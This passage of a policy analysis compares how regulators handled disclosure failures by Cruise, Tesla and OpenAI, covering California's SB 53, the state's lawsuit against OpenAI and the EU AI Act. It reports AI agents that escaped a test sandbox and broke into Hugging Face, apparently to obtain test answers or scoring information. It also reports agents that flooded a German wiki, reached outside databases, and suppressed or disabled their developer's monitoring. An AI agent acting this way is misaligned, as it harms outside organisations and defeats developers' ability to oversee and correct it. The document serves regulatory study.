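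The case against the suspension is that Cruise had shared the evidence, even though it had not explained it. It contacted every agency within a day and gave NHTSA the video before filing its first written report. If a regulator responds to this with the second-harshest sanction in the pyramid, it has only one harsher sanction left for a company that destroys its logs. The CPUC's fine has a similar but smaller problem. On 5 October the commission asked Cruise for information and gave it until 19 October to reply, so most of the 15 days it penalised came before that deadline. Cruise should still have mentioned the dragging when it spoke to the commission by phone. The job losses also extended well beyond the people who had briefed the regulators.

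On balance, an immediate suspension was justified as a safety measure, but it is harder to defend as an open-ended punishment for the omission. The DMV combined the two purposes, which made it impossible to tell how much more leniently it would have treated a candid company.

That affects whether the next company has a reason to be candid. Suppose a suspension lasting only until the software is fixed costs $50 million, a longer one costs $500 million, and the fines for concealment add $2 million. If a candid company gets the short suspension and a secretive one gets the long suspension and the fines, candour costs no more on average than concealment when the chance of being caught is at least 50/502, or about 10 percent. If both get the long suspension, the chance has to be at least 500/502, or about 99.6 percent. A regulator can make the difference in treatment clear by issuing two orders,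 one that ends when the developer has fixed the fault and another that ends when its reporting has passed an outside check.

### Tesla's late crash reports

NHTSA has since examined a much larger set of reporting problems under the same order. On 19 August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It submitted many of the late reports in a single batch. According to NHTSA's opening summary (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

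NHTSA began near the base of the enforcement pyramid, with a request for information. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 25 September, listed more than 120 reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. It also asked Tesla to identify every reportable crash that customers had raised in claims but Tesla had not reported. A revised request on 10 October replaced that demand with narrower questions about how Tesla handled such claims and why it had not reported one crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver. NHTSA extended the deadline from 6 to 21 November 2025. At that stage, it had neither found a violation nor imposed a penalty in the inquiry.

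NHTSA's letters gave a maximum penalty of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's one-day report stayed uncorrected for 31 days and its ten-day report for 23. At Tesla's daily maximum of $27,874, those 54 days would cost about $1.5 million, almost exactly what Cruise paid, although NHTSA did not explain how it reached that sum. The cap for a series equals about 5,000 days at the maximum daily penalty, so 120 reports would reach it if each was six weeks late.

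Whether Tesla owes anything depends on when it received notice, because the order's deadlines run from then. If a faulty data system kept crash data from reaching Tesla, a report filed months after a crash could still be on time. If employees or customers had already told the company about the crash, the same report could be months late. Running deadlines from notice gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report, a gap that a duty to detect incidents would close.

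The two companies were treated differently partly because they faced different agencies. NHTSA took almost a year to fine Cruise, so its slow start with Tesla was not unusual. The fast and costly sanction against Cruise came from a state department that could suspend its permits, which NHTSA cannot do. That sanction also followed a crash that hospitalized a woman, and officials' discovery that they had missed the worst part of it. Tesla's late reports may have deprived NHTSA of more information in total, but no single meeting gave officials reason to feel deceived.

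## OpenAI's agent incidents and California's response

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 began on the company's own computers, unlike the Cruise crash, which police and bystanders knew about immediately because it happened on a public street. The incidents involved AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The two best-known incidents came to light because the agents had reached other organisations' systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in November. The dispute concerns both what the agents did and how much the company told people about it.

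### What OpenAI disclosed and when

OpenAI published incident reports on 20 and 21 July. The first described a model for long tasks that had misbehaved during internal use. The second described a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A verification engineer called both reports "unusually candid" in the Foretellix CTO Blog's *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents*.

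OpenAI had been testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems that investigated the episode, thought they were mainly looking for information on how OpenAI scored it.

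California Attorney General Bonta writes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims it did not notice the attack and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. He alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

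Accounts of the attack's size differ, partly because they count different things. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) refers to a single agent, while Bonta refers to hundreds. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and the attack consisted of roughly 17,600 actions. Xinhua also reports 700 agents. These accounts all describe one intrusion that lasted about two and a half days.

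OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but anyone who read only OpenAI's would have wrongly thought that no customer data was affected.

OpenAI promised a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and a technical report to follow (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a report acknowledging that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. METR also released a report that month, which it described as a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

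An investigation of that scope can explain what the agents did in July, but not how many other incidents OpenAI knew about or who decided what to publish. To judge whether OpenAI had mishandled disclosure, a regulator would need something closer to the Cruise lawyers' record of who knew what and when.

### The German wiki

On 4 September, nine days after OpenAI's August report, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective made public another incident, on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before OpenAI's agents filled it with roughly 17,000 posts. (The similar figure of 17,600 refers to actions in the Hugging Face attack.) Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from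 the wiki's edit history.

OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If so, they may already have known when OpenAI published its August report.

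OpenAI's silence was a disclosure failure only if the company owed anyone a report. Its agents filled a disused wiki with posts, and there is no sign that this hurt anyone. The Next Web pointed out that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category. The incident still showed that OpenAI's agents could act on the public internet without anyone stopping them. A regulator that had heard about it in August could have asked what else the agents had reached.

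### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. It promised a framework in the coming weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases where a model acts against the instructions or goals its developer gave it. The framework sets out which examples OpenAI will report, how the disclosure process works and what each report will include. OpenAI published it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing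 a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

OpenAI calls the framework voluntary. A voluntary framework can cover unusual events like the wiki posts, which a legal definition might miss, and OpenAI can update it faster than a legislature can amend a law. But OpenAI also decides which incidents qualify and can change the rules. If it leaves an incident out, a regulator cannot impose a penalty under the framework and would have to show that the omission broke a law.

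### What SB 53 requires

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident.

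| Critical safety incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
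| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

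A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, when an incident is about to put someone's life at risk or could soon cause serious injury. US mine operators have only 15 minutes to report a death. Both California deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident, which favours companies with weak monitoring.

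Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The same cap applies if such a developer makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fails to follow the safety framework the law requires it to publish.

### How legislators narrowed the law

SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its definition of an incident included a model autonomously taking actions no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The attack on Hugging Face would have fit that definition more easily than the one in SB 53.

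Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. They removed a requirement for large developers to have annual independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The effect of the lower cap depends on how much a developer loses by reporting. If a concealed incident has a one-in-five chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the developer as much in lost business and lawsuits as reporting would, the penalty for concealment must be at least four times that cost to make reporting worthwhile. A $1 million penalty is therefore enough only if reporting costs the developer no more than $250,000; for a $10 million penalty, the limit is $2.5 million. Either cap could encourage a developer to report a minor embarrassment, but probably not a serious incident.

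### Why the incidents may have fallen outside SB 53

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack or the wiki posts, which rules out two of the four categories. The damage also appears to have been far below $1 billion. SB 53 would probably not cover the coding agent that wiped a hospital's appointments either, unless a patient was physically harmed.

The fourth category does not require an injury. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. That exclusion might not apply here, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks. The state would first have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI. An agent that escapes by finding a gap in a badly built sandbox has not deceived anyone. Bonta does allege that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them.

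The state would also have to show that the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could occur, and the agents carried one out against a real company. But OpenAI could argue that access to five datasets falls far below the law's thresholds.

A later disclosure may fit the fourth category better because it involved OpenAI's own controls and agents the company was using internally for work. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that these agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. To qualify, the agents' behavior would still have to amount to deception and demonstrate greater catastrophic risk.

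SB 53 might also apply through OpenAI's own promises. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that the company did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. However, OpenAI could argue that only a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is binding under SB 53. It published that document on 28 May to explain how its practices met California's law and the European code, and said that the Preparedness Framework included practices that went beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on detecting, responding to and externally reporting critical safety incidents, so the company had a written procedure two months before the attack.

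Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public-records law. OpenAI may therefore have filed one about the July attack without the public knowing.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September, and his office announced it the next day. OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire.

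A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

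Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. He alleges that by then OpenAI had handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations and withholding details of "the full universe of incidents".

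This accusation is hard to judge from outside. Companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena and hand over documents in stages, and 47 days is a short time for a large request. Redactions can protect trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. But OpenAI had told the state how many incidents there were, so it presumably had some kind of list. Handing over a list takes much less time than searching years of email, and refusing to provide it would look more like obstruction than delay.

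The state began with a request for information, as the enforcement pyramid recommends, but then sued over OpenAI's whole approach to testing. California law also lets the attorney general ask a court to enforce an investigative subpoena. That smaller step would have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI was withholding information it had to provide, but the dispute could have taken months while OpenAI kept testing new models. If Bonta believed the tests endangered the public, he had a reason to go directly to a lawsuit that could change them.

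### What OpenAI has admitted

Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning the state thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. OpenAI has accepted some of the underlying facts.

| Claim | Who makes it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Its agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the state | Admits it |
| Its agents wrote to outside websites, and it did not disclose this | Outside researchers | Admits it |
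| It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state, citing what OpenAI told it | Has not disputed it in its public reply |
| It publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents | The state | Has not addressed the number in its public reply |
| It missed or ignored warning signs before July | The state | Has not addressed the signs in its public reply |
| It obstructed the investigation | The state | Says it has engaged constructively |

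The figure of more than 80 comes from Bonta's account of what OpenAI told his office. Headwaters Wire notes that his press release gives it as "at least 80". Xinhua reports the figure of 27, about a third of the total.

The other 53 or more incidents are not necessarily disclosure failures, because OpenAI had no general duty to publish every loss of control. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have. The total of 80 comes from OpenAI itself, unlike the hospital bills that exposed unreported falls in nursing homes, so it cannot include incidents that the company failed to detect. OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the largest known attack before the victim called.

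Besides the July attack and the wiki incident, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to or attacked databases of widely used software code, public information websites, and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. He also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If the health data allegation is true, the people in those records had a stronger claim to be told than the readers of a disused wiki.

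### Unfair competition and public nuisance

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law. The complaint's title page cites both laws but not SB 53. That omission doesn't show whether he thinks OpenAI broke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful business practice, so the state can use it to sue over violations of other laws.

The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits unfair and fraudulent practices. Under the law, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. Bonta argues that OpenAI repeatedly promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while it kept testing models despite evidence that it could not contain them. A claim of this kind is easier to prove than the criminal charge against Cruise, which required intent.

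The state is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation, which the law does not define.

| If one violation is | Number | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
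| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action during the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A user misled by a safety promise (assuming one million) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California courts have often counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which would favour the last method. They also have discretion to keep the total reasonable. A developer estimating its penalty in advance could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so it can learn little from the law about how much more a hidden incident would cost than a reported one.

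Court orders may matter more to OpenAI than the penalty. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to stop its unfair practices, repay money that people and organisations lost, and give up any profits from those practices. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could delay every later product.

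The nuisance claim could lead to such an order. A public nuisance, such as blocking a public road, interferes with a right shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments. The claim suits a continuing danger because a court can order a company to end a nuisance before it causes worse harm. But the state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and most of the people Bonta describes have not yet been harmed. OpenAI can also point to the safeguards it has added since July.

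Neither law sets a specific penalty for an incomplete answer to a regulator. The state could win on both claims without the court deciding how much OpenAI should pay for any obstruction. The California DMV created a similar problem when it suspended Cruise for both unsafe driving and poor disclosure, which left the penalty for poor disclosure alone unclear.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit in a statement that Boone and Smalley both quote. He said that since the Hugging Face incident the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. It had also, he said, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for identifying and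 disclosing more cases of misalignment.

Pusateri added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office. He also said it wanted to share information and advance "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

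OpenAI took all the steps he listed before the state sued, which was a better response than Cruise's initial one. But the statement does not explain why OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki until researchers exposed it, or why it gave investigators so little information about the other incidents. Whether other companies have the same technical problem also matters little for disclosure, because each can still decide whether to report it.

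The complaint about being singled out is stronger as an argument about incentives. Bonta learned about more than 80 losses of control because OpenAI told him. He also cites OpenAI's October report about agents that disabled monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. A competitor that kept no count and published nothing would have given him much less to quote. Other developers may decide to investigate less or record less of what they find.

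Bonta could answer that he sued because OpenAI had not been candid enough. If a company admits to 80 incidents but withholds the details, letting it choose which ones to describe would reward partial disclosure. Both arguments could be right. The state could discourage disclosure less by saying what credit it would give for the incidents OpenAI reported voluntarily, and by seeking a separate penalty for anything the company withheld after 30 September.

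OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Those lawsuits give its lawyers another reason to be careful about what they hand over, because an admission in one case can become evidence in another.

On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" and put growth ahead of safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. He announced no new step in the case.

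### Changing what developers must report

A win for the state would not by itself change which incidents SB 53 covers. Newsom can act quickly through executive orders such as N-9-26, but these can only direct state agencies. Changing the law's definitions, deadlines or maximum penalty requires a new statute. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, has proposed amendments to SB 53.

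An amendment could, for example, require a report when an agent enters someone else's computer system without permission. This would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to be injured, and the regulator could check the developer's report against the victim's logs. It might not cover the wiki incident, since wikis are meant for outsiders to edit. It would also miss agents that compromise only their developer's own systems.

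A broader trigger would apply whenever an agent leaves the environment its developer confined it to, or disables the monitoring there. It would cover the wiki posts and the internal incidents as well. It would also avoid the question of whether an event demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which makes SB 53's fourth category so uncertain. That risk is a matter of opinion, but a developer usually knows what limits it set for an agent.

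The drawback is the volume of reports. If OpenAI's count is typical, a single developer could have dozens of such incidents a year. Most might be harmless, and the Office of Emergency Services could struggle to notice the serious ones. A developer might also set looser limits for its agents so that fewer of their actions counted as escapes. The state could ask for an immediate report when an agent reaches an outside system or disables monitoring, and for a regular list of the rest with the date, the model and what the agent reached. Bonta has been trying to get roughly the same information from OpenAI by subpoena.

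## The European AI Office's first enforcement steps

California sued OpenAI 47 days after serving its subpoena. The European Commission was looking into some of the same incidents, but by early December 2026 it had only asked questions. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Office can seek a fine of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover, or the removal of a model from the European market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents that happen while a developer is testing a model.

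### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could do damage across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must also "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures.

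Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition was written for AI systems, but Article 55 is about models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a coding agent with a set of permissions. The definition works well for a system with a known use, such as software that reads medical scans, because a failure there usually has an identifiable victim. But a model can do something alarming, such as copying its own weights to an outside server, before any of the four harms has happened. The model's developer may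 also know little about an accident in a system that another company built.

If a coding agent deletes a hospital's appointments and a patient becomes seriously ill after missing treatment, the developer has to report the incident. If nobody is hurt, the developer might still have to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, but not if staff restore the records from a backup, because the disruption would then be reversible.

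The Commission has not cleared this up. Its draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers only high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail on what to report and when. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the deadlines for a first report.

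| Deadline | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights |
| 10 days | Death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights |

The five-day category goes beyond the Act's definition, which does not mention cybersecurity. The attack on Hugging Face would fit this category much more easily than it would fit any of the four harms in Article 3(49).

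AI developers have ten days to report a death, which looks slow beside the 15 minutes that US mine operators have. Part of the difference is reasonable, since a mine operator knows at once where a miner died, while an AI developer may need time to connect a death to its model. But the developer must report a death if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even without proof.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and the developer's response. The developer can explain the root cause later. This avoids the problem in the Sago case, where a judge accepted that the mine's managers could investigate before calling anyone. The developer must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

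Developers that sign the Code also agree to look for incidents by monitoring media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code requires developers to consider them when they reassess risks. The Office may therefore hear about a near miss only when a developer reports something worse.

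Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives firms one less reason to stay silent, but it does not guarantee a lower penalty, and act legal was unsure whether the principle would hold in practice.

### The narrow and purposive readings

On the narrow reading, a developer has to report only when one of the four harms has occurred and the model was already on the EU market. The market condition comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that Article 2(8) puts such work outside the Act's scope.

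Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, holds this view. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him saying that the law "never envisaged" rogue agents escaping during testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the developer putting it into service.

The purposive reading interprets the Act by what it is meant to prevent. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

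The Act's wording partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the reporting duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Scannell's side could answer that a recital cannot extend an article, and that these passages concern the development of models that later go on sale.

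The purposive reading makes better sense of the Act, because developers test dangerous abilities before release, and loss of control is one of the systemic risks the Commission says the rules address. But the narrow reading fits the definitions better, and a court asked to uphold a large fine might well prefer to follow them.

The dispute could also depend on whether the OpenAI models involved were already available in the EU, which is not public. According to Tech Policy Press, the agent that attacked Hugging Face ran on two of the company's models. If either was already available, the exemption for research before release would not cover it. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, but in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

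The Commission may be able to avoid the reporting dispute. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A fine on that basis would punish poor containment but leave the reporting duty unsettled, so other developers would learn little about what they have to disclose.

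### What the AI Office can do

The duties in Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later. The list below orders its powers from mildest to most severe, with maximum fines taken from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Step | What the Office or the Commission does | Legal basis | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discusses its concerns with the developer | Article 91, before a request | None |
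| Simple request for information | Asks for documents or answers | Article 91 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| Binding demand | Repeats a request that the developer has not answered | Article 91 | The same, for continued silence |
| Access to the model | Evaluates the model itself | Article 92 | The same, for refusing access |
| Required measures | Tells the developer to comply or reduce a risk | Article 93 | The same, for not taking the measures |
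| Fine for the infringement | Penalises a breach of the Act, such as an unreported serious incident | Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limits the model's availability or removes it from the EU market | Article 93 | The same, for defying the order, besides the lost sales |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure sets the limit only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 does not distinguish between a simple request and a binding demand. In practice, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a new request if the first goes unanswered, and a developer that still does not reply risks a fine.

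The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Under the assumptions used for California's SB 53, including a one-in-five chance of exposure, that fine would make reporting worthwhile if reporting cost the developer up to €150 million. The equivalent limit under SB 53's cap is $250,000. But no developer will expect the maximum for a first failure. If a developer expects a twentieth of it, or €30 million, reporting is worthwhile only if it costs no more than €7.5 million.

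Using the same limit for every breach lets the Commission penalise a misleading answer as heavily as the incident it was meant to hide, but developers cannot tell from Article 101 how much more severely a lie would be punished than a late report. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer has made, including under the Code. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would suit late reports, but sets no daily rate. It leaves the detailed procedure to separate rules.

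The Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Cruise had no comparable hearing before California suspended its permits, though a suspension, unlike a fine, can be urgent.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers made that incident public on 11 September 2026, saying OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported a week later that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said its agents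 had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

If OpenAI's account is right, the RubyGems incident was probably not serious enough to report. If the researchers are right, it was an attempted cyberattack, but a failed attempt might count only as a near miss. The Office can compare OpenAI's logs with the registry's to find out which account is correct. Until it does, the missing report may reflect a misclassification, but it is not a proven disclosure failure.

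Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the incident in which its agents filled a German wiki with posts. Hennis wrote on 8 September that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed a serious incident report about it. Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Both cite the same Commission warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box", so one may have misunderstood which incident the spokesman meant. Euractiv's version is somewhat more likely because it had put questions to the Commission directly.

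If OpenAI reported the wiki posts, it told the Office about an event that probably fell below the legal threshold. If it did not, it reported only the worst of three known incidents, and Euractiv inferred from this that the company might be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). That was ten days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack. A public announcement can alert victims and other developers, but it does not replace a report to the AI Office, which would include the evidence and the chain of events.

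The Office did not uncover any of these incidents itself. It has since gained ways to do so, including 38 more employees, a confidential tool for whistleblowers and the right to interview a developer's staff. The European Commission also accepts complaints from companies that build products on a general-purpose model, including about unreported serious incidents. Those companies are unlikely to see a developer's internal tests, so the whistleblower tool is probably more useful for incidents like these.

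Members of the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, told the Commission in October that many incidents might be going unreported. This was a concern rather than an estimate, but the RubyGems incident had remained unknown to the public for about four months.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

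Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the safety requests had not gone to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. They covered three subjects:

- how developers protect their models and infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
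- how they monitor the use of a model after release

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Office also sent questions about copyright, and it contacted more than 30 companies in total. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reported that Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

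These subjects concern prevention more than disclosure, but the Office turned more directly to the incidents in the autumn. Euronews reported on 14 October that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether that judgement prompted the requests of 24 August or a later round, since Bloomberg's sources date the questions about the break-ins to October.

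Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission further asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Both companies replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. Neither company has been found to have broken the Act.

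### Does this follow the enforcement pyramid?

The order of events closely matches the pyramid. The Commission began with dialogue, moved to simple requests, then asked more specific questions when it wanted more detail. It had imposed no penalty by early December. The AI Office was still near the base of the pyramid more than four months after the Hugging Face attack, whereas Cruise lost its permits 22 days after its crash.

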